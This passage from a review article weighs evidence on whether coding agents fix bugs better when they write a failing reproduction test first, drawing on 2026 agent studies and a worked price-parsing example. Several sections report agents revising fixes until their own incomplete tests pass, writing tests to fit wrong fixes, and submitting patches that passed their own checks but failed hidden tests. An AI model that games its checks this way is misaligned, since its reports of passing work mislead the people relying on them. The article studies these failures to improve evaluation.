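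Fucci, Turhan and Juristo worked on all three of these studies, so the results don't independently confirm one another. Fucci and colleagues cite two controlled experiments by another group, Pančur and Ciglarič, who kept the length of the cycles comparable and also found no evidence that order mattered. *Why Research on Test-Driven Development is Inconclusive?* (2020) describes results in the wider literature as often contradictory.

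### Why a bug fix may be different

Defenders of reproduce-first can reply that nearly all of this work involved adding new features. When an agent writes a test for a function that doesn't exist yet, the test is bound to fail, so the agent learns nothing from the failure. With a bug, the failure already exists and the agent can observe it. If the agent wrongly blames the item at 50, a test that calls `total(["50"])` will pass on the old code and refute the theory before the agent has edited anything.

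This is a strong answer to the claim that an agent gains nothing because it plans the test and the fix together. The agent cannot plan the output of a program it hasn't run. The result gives it information that wasn't in the bug report and that can change the fix, whether or not the agent experiences any friction.

The reply is weaker against the argument about evidence. An agent that wrote the same test after its fix and ran it on the old code would also discover the mistake, though only after wasting effort on the wrong repair. The existing failure is a reason to run the buggy program before changing it. But a throwaway script is enough for that, so the permanent test can still come later.

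Some failures are also hard to observe. Baldassarre and colleagues cite a three-year case study at Nokia Siemens Networks, based on observing and interviewing eight people, which found test-driven development unsuitable for fixing bugs, especially those that are hard to reproduce because they need a particular environment. A study of eight people at one company can't settle the question for agents, and trials that vary the order on real bug reports test it more directly. But the defenders' reply helps least with these hard-to-reproduce bugs, because even though the failure exists, the agent may have no practical way to trigger it before attempting a fix.

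## Does writing the test first change what gets fixed?

The most direct evidence comes from Google, where Cheng and colleagues ran one agent on the same bugs many times and changed only its instructions about tests. The agent fixed almost the same number of bugs whether it was told to write the test before or after the fix. Three other studies from 2026 offer less direct evidence, and they also give little reason to expect a large benefit from writing the test first. But none of the four studies forced the agent to run a failing test before it edited the code, or checked whether the patches repaired the root cause.

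### The same bugs in a different order

The earlier figures on candidate tests also come from this Passerine trial. It used 120 bugs, more than half of them in C++ or Java, and no existing test reproduced any of the 120. For each attempt, the agent got one of five instructions: write only a fix, only a reproduction test, the test and then the fix, the fix and then the test, or both in any order. It made 2,400 attempts under each instruction, 20 per bug. A fix counted as correct if it passed the developer's test.

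All five sets included instructions for the agent to analyse the root cause and write a plan before editing any file. The trial therefore can't show whether diagnosis helps, but it does separate the test from the diagnosis, which the debugging skills by Vincent and Stainer combine.

The table compares the three sets of instructions that asked for both a fix and a test. Its first row leaves out runs that edited no file.

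| | Any order | Test first | Fix first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that edited a test file first | 25% | 79% | 4% |
| Correct fixes among all patches | 18% | 17% | 18% |
| Correct fixes among patches without a test | 14% | 19% | 11% |
| Correct fixes among patches with a test | 24% | 16% | 24% |
| Correct fixes among patches with a candidate test | 44% | 48% | 43% |
| Correct fixes among patches with a fail-to-pass test | 77% | 70% | 82% |

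The agent fixed the bug in 17% or 18% of runs whatever the order. All three orders also did about as well as the fix-only instructions when we count the bugs fixed at least once in 20 runs. Free order fixed six bugs that neither of the other orders fixed, compared with two for test first and one for fix first, but this slight lead is probably luck. Free order also fixed eight bugs that the fix-only runs never fixed and missed four that they did fix, but in 11 of these 12 cases the agent succeeded in exactly one run out of 20. Cheng and colleagues think randomness could explain the differences in both directions.

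Writing the test first didn't help the agent find the right place to edit either. In 22% to 25% of runs under each set of instructions except test-only, the agent edited a source file that the developer's fix also changed. This is some evidence against the claim that a reproduction helps locate the fault, but the measure is coarse. In the price program, for example, patches B and C edit the same file, but only C repairs the cause.

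Perhaps more surprisingly, Passerine fixed about as many bugs in the fix-only runs as it did when it also had to write tests. It has no tool for running a throwaway script, so it usually had to write a test to see the failure. About three-quarters of the fix-only runs never edited a test file, and most of those probably never reproduced the bug.

One weakness of the trial is that it instructed the agent to write the test first but didn't enforce the rule. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes declaring a test-first protocol from having the agent actually run the test and see it fail. Cheng and colleagues recorded which file the agent edited first, but they don't report how often it saw the test fail before writing the fix.

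Agents didn't always follow the instructed order, but that alone is unlikely to have hidden a large effect of the order. The share of runs that started with a test file was 75 percentage points higher under the test-first instructions than under the fix-first ones. If starting with the test had raised the success rate by four points in those runs, the overall success rate should have been about three points higher under the test-first instructions, but it was one point lower.

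The 25-step limit may have held back the test-first runs, which needed more steps because the agent had to run and debug its test. Some runs may have ended with a test and no fix, which would explain why test-first patches were correct less often when they contained a test (16%) than when they didn't (19%). With a higher limit, test-first might come out slightly ahead. The runs also used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, and Cheng and colleagues warn that newer models could change the comparison.

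Few studies compare writing tests first with writing them last. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), writing tests before new code led to higher pass rates than writing the code without tests, so the improvement may have come from having tests at all, regardless of when they were written.

### Choosing a patch by its test

The Google trial gives more support to the idea that a test is evidence of a correct fix. Patches with a candidate test were correct 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 17% or 18% for all patches. Easy bugs probably explain some of this difference, because the agent gets both the test and the fix right on them. But Cheng and colleagues report that a candidate test also helps pick out the better patches for the same bug. The figures are similar for all three orders, which fits the sceptics' argument that a test is equally good evidence no matter when the agent wrote it.

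More than half of the patches with a candidate test were still wrong. Cheng and colleagues added a review step in which a language model used the bug report, the patch and the test log to judge whether the test had failed because of the bug. Patches that also passed this review were correct 45% to 50% of the time, barely better than without it. Patches with a fail-to-pass test were correct much more often, 70% to 82% of the time, but identifying those tests requires the reference fix.

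Requiring a candidate test is also a poor rule because it would reject more than half of the correct fixes. When the agent could write the test and the fix in either order, only 41% of correct fixes came with a candidate test.

Google faces this problem because Passerine makes many patches for each bug and sends at most one to a human reviewer. The usual selector first discards patches that fail checks. It then groups identical fixes, picks a patch from the largest group, and prefers shorter patches in a tie. This makes it less likely to pick patches with tests. Two runs that write the same fix will rarely write the same test, so their patches end up in separate small groups, and the tests also make them longer.

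Cheng and colleagues compared several selectors on the 2,400 free-order patches. Every selector rejected any patch whose test did not fail on the buggy code, but they differed in how they treated patches without tests. The first column below covers only bugs that the agent fixed correctly at least once.

| Selector | Bugs where it chose a correct fix | Chosen patches with a correct fix | Chosen patches with a correct fix and a fail-to-pass test |
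|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores whether there is a test | 81% | 30% | 8% |
| Prefers a patch with a test | 76% | 31% | 16% |
| Rejects every patch without a test | 54% | 32% | 24% |

Rejecting patches without tests lost a third of the bugs for which the usual selector chose a correct patch, and the chosen patches were hardly more likely to be correct. But a chosen patch was three times as likely to include both a correct fix and a valid test, which Google's reviewers want. The middle option groups the fixes without considering tests, then chooses a patch with a test from the winning group if there is one. Cheng and colleagues favour this option, and their results support it. Tests seem more useful for choosing between patches than as a requirement for accepting them.

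Cheng and colleagues inspected 63 free-order runs that had edited the right files but still fell short. The most common problem was a patch without a test, usually because the agent had written one and deleted it before finishing. In 77% of these cases the agent treated the test as temporary, and in the rest it couldn't get the test to work. A strict test requirement would have rejected these patches even if the agent had reproduced the bug properly.

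They also found fixes that the agent had fitted to its own test. The agent had either misdiagnosed the bug or revised the fix until it passed an incomplete test. Suppose an agent working on the price program tests only "1,200" and writes a fix that removes the first comma. Its test fails before the fix and passes afterwards, but the program still can't read "1,200,000". The patch would fail a developer's test that included a price that large.

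Agents also fitted tests to fixes. Some wrote a test around a finished but wrong fix, saw it pass and stopped looking for mistakes. Others abandoned a correct fix because an unrelated or unreliable test had failed. So a bad test can do harm whether it is written before or after the fix.

### Asking for more tests, or none

Getting agents to write more tests does not seem to help much either. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) first looked at public runs of six models on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. All six used mini-SWE-agent, with a prompt that recommended testing edge cases but left the details to the model. GPT-5.2 created test files for only 2.4% of the issues and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%.

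Models differ in many other ways, so Chen and colleagues then changed the prompt for four of them. They told two models to write at least one new test file per issue and the other two to write none.

| Model | New instruction | Issues where the model started or stopped writing test files | Issues solved before and after | Newly solved / no longer solved | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
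| GPT-5.2 | write tests | 93.2% | 359, 359 | 27 / 27 | −2.8 to 2.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | write tests | 36.8% | 371, 366 | 17 / 22 | −3.4 to 1.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | write none | 68.0% | 317, 304 | 43 / 56 | −6.4 to 1.2 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | write none | 74.6% | 300, 291 | 48 / 57 | −5.8 to 2.2 |

None of the changes in the number of solved issues is statistically significant. GPT-5.2 began writing test files for nearly every issue and still solved 359, the same number as before. It solved 27 issues it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved. The tests may have helped on some issues and hurt on others, or the model's results may simply vary from run to run. There is no way to tell which, because each model attempted each issue only once per prompt.

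Both models that had to stop writing test files solved fewer issues. Together they failed 113 issues that they solved when they could write test files, and solved 91 that they had failed. If each of those 204 changes were equally likely to go either way, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in seven, so this is at most a hint that test files help. The intervals still include a loss of about six percentage points. Kimi also used 49% fewer input tokens without the test files, so even if test files help a little, they may not be worth the extra tokens.

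This experiment varied whether agents wrote test files, which is different from whether they reproduced the bug first. An agent that obeyed the ban on writing test files could still trigger the bug with a one-line command or run the project's existing tests. An agent that obeyed the instruction to write tests could do so after the fix and never run them on the old code. Many of the files were also not strictly tests. On the issues it solved with test files, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 print statements and only five assertions, which make a test fail if a condition is false. Printing a wrong total does not make a test fail, although the agent may learn from reading it. The results are therefore evidence against writing tests for their own sake, but they are little evidence about whether it helps to see a test fail before fixing the bug.

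In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) limited how three coding agents could run project code while working on 200 issues from SWE-bench. In the strictest condition, they told the agent not to run tests and left the project's dependencies uninstalled, so it was practically impossible for the agent to see a test fail before fixing the bug. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 solved 63% of the issues in this condition and 64% with no restriction. For Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex together, the two conditions differed by 1.25 percentage points, which is not statistically significant.

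Their records also suggest that reproducing the bug added so little because reading the report and the code was usually enough for these bugs. When Claude Code was free to run code, it ran a reproduction in 55% of the cases it solved, but fewer than half of these runs helped it locate the fault. It edited a correct file more than 95% of the time either way.

This result may not hold for other bugs, because the issues are public and the models may have seen the fixes during training. To rule this out, Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-Coder, an older model trained before the release of SWE-bench Verified. It solved 10% of the issues with or without running code. But the issues and their fixes were public before the benchmark was released, so this model may have seen them too. A difference would also be hard to detect at a success rate of 10%.

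Lin and colleagues also found that when the two commercial agents failed to resolve an issue, the patch had passed the agent's own checks in 81% to 100% of cases, which is a reason to distrust an agent's own passing tests.

### Test-first instructions and broken tests

In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) report the least favourable result for test-first instructions. They counted the tests that passed before the agent's patch and failed after it, because a patch can fix one bug and break something else. Their agent ran Qwen3-Coder 30B, a fairly small model that they had compressed to run on consumer hardware, on 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified. Test-first instructions raised the share of broken tests from 6.08% to 9.94%, and the agent still solved 31 issues. A third version added a map showing which existing tests to check after changing each file, and the share fell to 1.82%.

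Alonso and colleagues call the increase the "TDD Prompting Paradox". But they also list five issues with especially severe damage, which account for most of the broken tests in both of the first two versions. On django-13089, for example, the default agent broke four of 352 tests and the test-first agent broke all 352. On astropy-13977, the default agent broke all 322 tests and the test-first agent broke only four. The last row of the table shows the totals without these five issues.

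| | Default prompt | Test-first instructions | Test-first with test map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues solved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Patches submitted | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Broken tests, all issues | 562 of 9,245 (6.1%) | 799 of 8,040 (9.9%) | 155 of 8,536 (1.8%) |
| Broken tests, five listed issues | 406 of 754 | 687 of 1,005 | 12 of 322 |
| Broken tests, other issues | 156 of 8,491 (1.8%) | 112 of 7,035 (1.6%) | 143 of 8,214 (1.7%) |

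Outside the five issues, all three versions broke almost the same share of tests, and the test-first agent did slightly better than the default one. The five issues still count, because a patch that breaks hundreds of tests is a real failure, but they are too few to show that test-first instructions cause such failures. The default agent submitted no patch on two of the five, so it could not break any tests there. The test-first agent broke 251 tests on those two issues, out of its total of 799.

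Counting patches that broke tests, instead of counting broken tests, also removes most of the difference. With the default prompt, 26 of 86 patches broke at least one test, and with test-first instructions, 25 of 75 did. The test-first agent submitted fewer patches that failed to solve the issue (44, compared with 55).

Alonso and colleagues suggest that the long instructions took up space the model needed for the project's code, and that the test-first agent attempted more ambitious changes. Both explanations are plausible for a small model that could hold only 32,000 tokens at a time. The researchers caution that the most capable models may not behave this way. They ran no significance tests and don't report whether the agent actually wrote its tests first. The study provides weak evidence that test-first instructions do harm and none that they help.

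### What agents do when nobody sets the order

Most agents write the fix before the test when they can choose the order, as Passerine did in the free-order runs. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, found much the same with 18 newer models, all run in GitHub's Copilot CLI agent on SWE-bench Verified.

They took 6,728 patches that had solved their issue and replayed each run to find out when the agent wrote each part of the patch. They then removed the parts one at a time and reran the benchmark's tests to see which the fix needed. In 5,439 of the patches, the agent had added or changed tests and they could trace when:

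- In 52.0%, the agent wrote all of these test edits after the last code edit that the fix needed.
- In 31.3%, it wrote at least some of them in the same step as that code edit, and none earlier.
- In 16.7%, it wrote at least one test edit before it.

Only 8.7% of the patches came from runs that showed a test failing before the fix and passing afterwards. So even when an agent writes its test early, it often doesn't confirm that the test fails before fixing the bug, or leaves no record of doing so.

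Models varied widely in how often their patches with test edits showed a test going from failing to passing. The rate was 38.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 29.1% for GPT-6.1 Sol, and these two models supplied more than half of all such cases. Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of only 0.5%, yet it solved 89.4% of the benchmark, compared with 84.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 79.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol. A model can evidently score very high on the benchmark while rarely leaving behind a test that it saw fail.

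These figures don't show that the red step is useless, because Goel and colleagues looked only at successful patches and so can't compare success rates with and without it. They also counted only tests that remained in the final patch. An agent that wrote a scratch script, watched it fail, fixed the bug and deleted the script would not be counted, so agents may reproduce bugs first much more often than 8.7% suggests. The 16.7%, however, may overstate how often the test came first, because it includes tests written between two edits to the code.

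The late tests were still fairly good at catching mistakes. Goel and colleagues ran mutation testing on 271 issues, and the agents' tests killed 68.1% of the 1,962 mutants, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's own tests. Since most of the agents' tests came with or after the fix, this supports Böckeler's view that an agent doesn't have to work test-first to produce useful regression tests. But these tests accompanied correct fixes, so the result may not apply to tests that an agent writes to match a wrong fix.

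### Does the order reduce symptom patches?

Writing the test first now seems unlikely to have a large effect on benchmark scores, at least for bugs like those in SWE-bench and at Google. It is still unclear whether it leads to fewer patches that fix a symptom instead of the cause, because all four studies graded patches with tests and none labelled which of the two each patch fixed.

Hidden tests catch some symptom patches. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) examines 12 issues that no agent had solved, though each needed only a small patch. The best agents found the right file every time. In ten of the 12 cases, they patched the symptom or misjudged how far the fix should reach, and the patches passed the agents' own tests. In one case, the plotting library Matplotlib doubled a figure's resolution whenever a program saved and reloaded it. The agent adjusted the scaling in four files of display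 code, whereas the developers changed three lines in the code that saves the figure.

The sample includes only issues that every agent failed, so ten out of 12 is not an estimate of how common symptom patches are. The Matplotlib case suggests why writing a failing test first might not prevent them. An agent that loads the figure and sees the doubled resolution has reproduced the bug, but it can't tell from that number whether the fault is in the saving code or the display code.

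A better trial would use a gate to force the red step in one group, leave the order free in another, and have experts label each patch as a symptom patch or a repair of the root cause. Nobody seems to have published such a trial in 2026, although several projects have done parts of it:

- *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) varies how strictly a system enforces test-driven development while keeping the agent, the model and the tests the same. Its agents build new web applications, however, so they have no reported bug to reproduce.
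- *ExecCritic* (2026) has one agent write a test and another repair the code, and the second agent cannot change the test. Strong tests improved the repairs on SWE-bench Verified, but weak ones could make them worse. The benchmark's tests graded the results, so the cause remained unlabelled.
- Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, run each reproduction on the patched code and again with the patch removed, and give it no credit if it passes both times. This enforces a form of the red step after the fix. Their system solved 52.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 46.8% for eight ordinary attempts per issue, but it also spread its attempts over different places in the code, so the check may deserve only part of the credit.

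Sorting patches by whether they fix the root cause or only a symptom is feasible but laborious. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) does this for 305 security patches. Of the 153 patches Codex produced, 34 (22%) fixed only a symptom, often at the place where the program crashed. Kumushi, a system built to look for the root cause, produced 152 patches, of which 23 (15%) fixed only a symptom. The study compares two tools and does not vary when either one writes a test.

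Even this seven-point gap is not statistically significant. A trial would need roughly 470 labelled patches in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, and more if the order of test and fix has a smaller effect.

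## Can a valid reproduction test let a symptom patch through?

An agent can follow reproduce-first and still leave the defect in place. Suppose it writes a fail-to-pass test, sees the test fail because of the reported bug, and then changes the code until the test passes. The passing test shows that the program now behaves correctly on the test's inputs, but not where the agent made the repair or whether it works for other inputs. For this reason, *Automatic Programming* (2024) calls any set of inputs and expected outputs an incomplete specification of what a program should do.

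### Three valid tests for one bug

How much a test misses depends on what it checks. For the price program, an agent could write any of these:

```python
def test_1():
    total(["1,200", "50"])    # fails only if this crashes

def test_2():
    assert total(["1,200", "50"]) == 1250

def test_3():
    assert total(["1,200", "50"]) == 1250
    assert tax("1,200") == 240
```

| | Old code | Patch A: `total` skips every `None` | Patch B: `total` strips commas | Patch C: `parse_price` strips commas |
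|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1: no crash in `total` | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Test 2: `total` returns 1250 | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Test 3: `total` returns 1250 and `tax` returns 240 | fails | fails | fails | passes |

All three tests fail on the old code and pass with patch C, so they are fail-to-pass tests. They would get the same score on TDD-Bench Verified, which also measures whether a test runs the repaired lines, because each runs the line that patch C changes.

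Test 1 accepts both symptom patches because it doesn't check the result, and test 2 still accepts patch B because it never calls `tax`. A good reproduction test therefore checks for the right value, not just the absence of an error, and reaches the defect through more than one code path.

The right value is usually in the bug report or easy to work out. The second path is harder to find because the customer never mentioned `tax`, so the agent has to diagnose the bug first.

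Even test 3 would pass if an agent stripped the commas separately in `total` and in `tax`, leaving `parse_price` unable to read "1,200". Testing `parse_price("1,200")` directly would catch this patch, but not one that removes only the first comma. Adding tests rules out more bad patches, but no finite set of tests rules out all of them.

A test shouldn't check where a repair is made, though, because a bug often has several good repairs. Lu and colleagues describe a bug in the database Redis, where a script could pass a number in scientific notation to a command that accepts only plain integers. One correct patch changes how Redis formats numbers from scripts, and another changes a number-conversion library that Redis includes. A test that checks the stored value accepts both patches, but a test that required a call to a particular function would reject a good repair.

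An agent can also write a test that is too narrow because it checks only the suspected cause. *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026) describes a bug in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Summing the entries of an n-by-n identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, gave 0 instead of n. The agent's first patch corrected the formula for a single entry, and a test of one entry would have passed. The full sum was still wrong because the code for sums couldn't simplify the new formula. A second agent caught this by checking the full sum, as a user would. Testing both the reported behaviour and the suspected cause is safest.

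Programmers who already know the right fix also write tests that are too narrow. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu et al., 2025) describes a function in the plotting library seaborn that was supposed to handle missing values when fitting a curve to x and y. The developers' test removed x and y from the same rows. One agent's patch passed this test even though it raised an error whenever x and y had different numbers of values left. A new test with values missing only from x exposed the mistake.

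### Patches fitted to the test

Researchers noticed this problem long before language models could write patches. A patch can pass the available tests and still keep the fault, a problem now usually called overfitting. Lu and colleagues cite *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) for this observation. *ComPass* (2026) cites another 2015 study, by Qi and colleagues, which found that most of the patches that passed their tests were wrong.

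Coding agents make the problem worse in one respect, because they often write the test themselves and then revise the patch until it passes. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that once a test has shaped a patch, it can no longer serve as unseen evidence for that patch. The paper discusses an experiment on the 449 issues of TDD-Bench Verified that revised Agentless patches against tests generated by e-Otter++. After revision, more patches passed the generated tests, but some of these still failed the benchmark's own evaluation. In a further experiment, the system could see the benchmark's own reproduction tests, and some patches passed those but failed other tests that it couldn't see. Cheng and colleagues also found fixes at Google that the agent had fitted to its own test.

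Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability*, counted how often a patch passed the agent's own reproduction test but failed the hidden tests. They used records of two agents working on SWE-bench Verified with models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. This happened on 17% to 26% of the issues SWE-agent patched, or 18% to 30% in a second count in the same paper, but on only 4% to 5% for Agentless.

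Ceka and colleagues credit Agentless's fixed workflow for the lower figure, but the cause could instead be that its patches passed its own reproductions less often than SWE-agent's patches passed theirs. Fewer of them could then pass the reproduction and fail the hidden tests. The figures for both agents also include reproductions that never captured the bug, since only 41% to 57% triggered it. The study therefore shows that a pass on the agent's own test was often misleading, but not how often this was because a valid test was too narrow.

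In the same study, agents solved issues with two to five hidden fail-to-pass tests less often than issues with at most one. This was true of every agent, and the two groups of issues had nearly the same mix of difficulty ratings. Ceka and colleagues suggest that the extra tests catch patches that would otherwise pass by accident. That is plausible, but issues with more tests may also require more changes to the program.

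### A valid test that led to half a fix

*SWE-Doctor*, by Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), examines how valid tests affect an agent. The researchers started with mini-SWE-agent, which normally writes its own reproduction test, edits the code and runs the test again. They replaced the test-writing step with one of three specialised test generators and kept everything else the same. e-Otter++ and Issue2Test write a test and revise it based on how it runs. AssertFlip writes a test that passes on the buggy code and then reverses its checks. All versions used GPT-5.4 on the same 100 bugs from SWE-bench Verified.

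The numbers in brackets show how many of the same issues the original agent solved.

| Source of the test | Issues solved | Solved where the new test was fail-to-pass | Solved where it was fail-to-fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent itself | 74 of 100 | | |
| e-Otter++ | 71 of 100 | 34 of 50 (35) | 37 of 50 (39) |
| Issue2Test | 71 of 100 | 33 of 42 (33) | 38 of 58 (41) |
| AssertFlip | 73 of 100 | 56 of 70 (54) | 17 of 30 (20) |

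The specialised generators didn't help overall. Fail-to-fail tests unsurprisingly did no good, but fail-to-pass tests made almost no difference either. When the agent had a fail-to-pass test, it still failed to solve 20% to 32% of the issues.

The gaps between the versions are too small to show that the generators did harm. When Guo and colleagues later ran mini-SWE-agent five times on a different set of 50 issues, with a smaller model, its success rate typically varied by about two percentage points from run to run. Every version in this comparison also reproduced the bug before fixing it, so the results can't show whether that order matters. They do suggest that replacing one reproduction test with another, even a valid one, rarely changes whether the agent finds the full fix.

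To find out why, the researchers looked at issues that had a valid test and that the original agent had solved but a modified version had not. Often the issue report required several things and the test covered only one. The researchers don't give a count, but they describe one case, django-13512, in detail.

According to the bug report, admin pages in the web framework Django displayed Chinese characters in JSON data as codes like `\u4e2d`. Django produced this text in two places, one for editable fields and one for read-only fields. Both called the same Python function, which replaces such characters with codes unless the caller turns this off.

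The test from e-Otter++ displayed an editable field containing the Chinese word for China and checked that the field showed the word rather than its code. The test was valid because it failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. The agent corrected the editable field and submitted its patch after the test passed, but the read-only page still showed codes.

This is a partial patch much like patch B, and a test of the read-only page would have rejected it. The complete fix in the price program changed the shared function, but here that function belongs to Python, so Django's developers changed both calls instead. A workflow that only told the agent to find the function where the codes came from would have led it to code it couldn't change. The agent needed to find every place in Django that used the function to display this data.

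### Several tests and a debugger

Guo and colleagues built SWE-Doctor to deal with both kinds of test. It works in three stages:

1. A language model lists the separate behaviours that the bug report requires. For each one, the system finds the code that is probably involved and writes a test. It runs the test on the old code and revises it until it fails for the stated reason, and it discards tests that crash before reaching the relevant code.
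2. An agent runs each test in a debugger, a tool that can pause a program and show the values inside it. The agent works backwards from the failure to a likely cause and writes down the location, the path from cause to failure, and a suggested repair. The system rejects any diagnosis that the agent reached without looking at the running program.
3. mini-SWE-agent writes the patch with the list of behaviours and the diagnoses in front of it. Before submitting, it has to go through the list again and check that the patch covers each behaviour.

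For django-13512, the first stage should ideally produce one test for the editable field and another for the read-only page. Even a test with the wrong expected result can be useful in the second stage, because it may still run the faulty code and show what goes wrong there.

The researchers tested the system with five models on 436 bugs from SWE-bench Verified and 107 from the harder SWE-bench Pro. They compared it with mini-SWE-agent and live-SWE-agent, which builds its own tools as it works. The table shows averages over the five models.

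| | SWE-bench Verified | Cost per issue | SWE-bench Pro | Cost per issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 73.7% | $0.23 | 50.5% | $0.52 |
| live-SWE-agent | 71.8% | $0.22 | 51.4% | $0.40 |
| SWE-Doctor | 75.7% | $0.43 | 59.4% | $0.64 |

SWE-Doctor came first with every model on both benchmarks, although sometimes by only one issue. Its advantage on harder bugs looks real, because it persisted when the researchers ran 50 of the SWE-bench Pro issues five times with GPT-5.4-mini. SWE-Doctor averaged 54.0%, compared with 42.4% for mini-SWE-agent and 45.2% for live-SWE-agent. It also cost more, and no comparison gave the other agents the same budget, so some of the lead may come from the extra spending.

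It is less clear which part of the system prevents partial patches. On the same kind of 50-issue sample, the full system solved 56% in one run. It solved 46% to 48% with a single test from an existing generator instead of its own set, and 48% with its own tests but no debugger stage. mini-SWE-agent solved 44%. The test set and the debugger stage each seem to add four or five solved issues.

Guo and colleagues conclude that several tests help mainly when the tests are valid, and that the debugger helps mainly when they aren't. But their percentages are based on very few issues. Where the tests were fail-to-pass, SWE-Doctor without its debugger solved 9 of 15 issues and mini-SWE-agent solved 8. Where they were fail-to-fail, adding the debugger raised the number solved from 13 to 17 of 32. One extra issue is very weak evidence that several tests prevent partial patches. The full comparison on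 SWE-bench Pro is more encouraging, since SWE-Doctor solved 65.4% of the issues with fail-to-pass tests and mini-SWE-agent solved 57.1%, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the extra tests because SWE-Doctor also had the debugger.

A single test can also lead an agent to the cause if its failure message is informative. *ExecCritic* describes a case in which Sphinx, a documentation tool, garbled a parameter's type in its output. The agent first edited an unrelated part of Sphinx. The test then failed and showed the garbled text, and the agent moved to the faulty code, which splits a parameter's type from its name. The agent left its useless first edit in the patch, but the official tests still passed.

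### Trying the tests on thousands of patches

In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu and colleagues collected 82,579 patches that various agents had written for 619 tasks, an average of 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches per task. They counted a patch as correct if it passed the benchmark's official tests. For each task, a new agent read the report and wrote its own tests, and the researchers ran these on the old code, the reference fix and every collected patch.

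For task number $i$, they recorded three things:

- $g_i$ is 1 if the agent's tests fail on the old code and pass on the reference fix, and 0 otherwise.
- $w_i$ is the share of incorrect patches that the tests reject.
- $c_i$ is the share of correct patches that the tests accept.

Averaging each of these over all $N$ tasks gives the gold recognition rate, the wrong patch detection rate and the correct patch acceptance rate. The strictest measure, the joint validation rate, counts only the tasks where the tests got everything right:

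$$\text{joint validation rate} = \frac{\text{number of tasks with } g_i = w_i = c_i = 1}{N}$$

Suppose the collection for the price program contains two incorrect patches, A and B, and one correct patch, C. Test 2 has $g = 1$ and $c = 1$, but it rejects only A, so $w = 0.5$ and the task doesn't count towards the joint rate. Test 3 is correct on all three measures.

| Model | Valid on the reference fix | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks with every incorrect patch rejected | Tasks with everything right |
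|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.29% | 88.57% | 50.20% | 47.66% | 9.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.11% | 83.74% | 62.19% | 34.89% | 7.92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.17% | 85.91% | 66.76% | 32.47% | 7.11% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.12% | 80.24% | 40.64% | 49.43% | 5.98% |

GPT-5.6-sol had the highest joint rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 11.5%. It wrote valid tests for 367 tasks, but those tests classified every patch correctly on only 57 of them. Its tests rejected half of the correct patches, so many of the errors were correct patches rejected rather than incorrect patches accepted.

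Valid tests often let incorrect patches through, even when written by Opus 5, one of the best test writers in the study. Its tests were valid on 422 tasks but rejected every incorrect patch on only 201. Even if all 201 were among the 422, the other 221 valid test suites (52% of the 422) let at least one incorrect patch through.

Catching all of about 89 incorrect patches is a very demanding standard, and an agent submits only one patch. Opus 5's tests rejected 86% of incorrect patches on average, but the chance that a wrong patch passes a valid test is probably higher than the remaining 14%. The average includes invalid tests, many of which reject nearly every patch, including correct ones. An agent's own patch is also more likely to pass than someone else's, because the agent keeps revising it until it does.

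Some patches that get through aren't symptom patches. One task concerned the web server Caddy, which refused to start if a default setting listed more than one network address. GPT-5.6-sol wrote a valid test that ignored the order of the addresses. The official tests check the order, so the agent's test accepted a patch that they reject. The agent's test also required an error when the setting was empty. The official tests don't require one, so the agent's test rejected a patch that they accept. The bug report mentions neither the order of the addresses nor an empty setting.

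The benchmark also leaves out the easiest tasks, so the percentages would probably look better on ordinary bugs.

Tests that separate good patches from bad ones may also make better training data. The researchers trained one model on each of two equally large sets of test-writing examples, the first selected for reproducing the issue and the second for judging many patches correctly. The model trained on the second set fixed 70.2% of SWE-bench Verified issues per attempt, compared with 69.5% for the first. It was also ahead on two other benchmarks, by one percentage point or less. The researchers didn't test whether these small differences could be due to chance.

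### Security bugs

Repairing a security vulnerability often starts from an input that already triggers the failure, so the agent has a reproduction before it changes the code. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* explains that the usual automatic checks are to run that input again on the patched program, rerun the project's tests and sometimes try variations of the input. A patch can pass these checks and still leave the defect reachable by another route. *PatchIsland* (2026) mentions an extreme case in which a patch passes by removing the critical function.

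Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, gave three agents Linux kernel crashes, each with a program that triggers the crash. They ran the program 25 times on each patched kernel because many of these crashes don't happen every time. The agents stopped 74% of the crashes at the first attempt, but only about 20% of their patches closely matched the developers' fix. The rest were not necessarily symptom patches, because the language model that compared the patches accepted only the same structure and logic, and would count a good repair with a different design as a mismatch. The 20% is therefore better read as a lower bound on good repairs than as an estimate.

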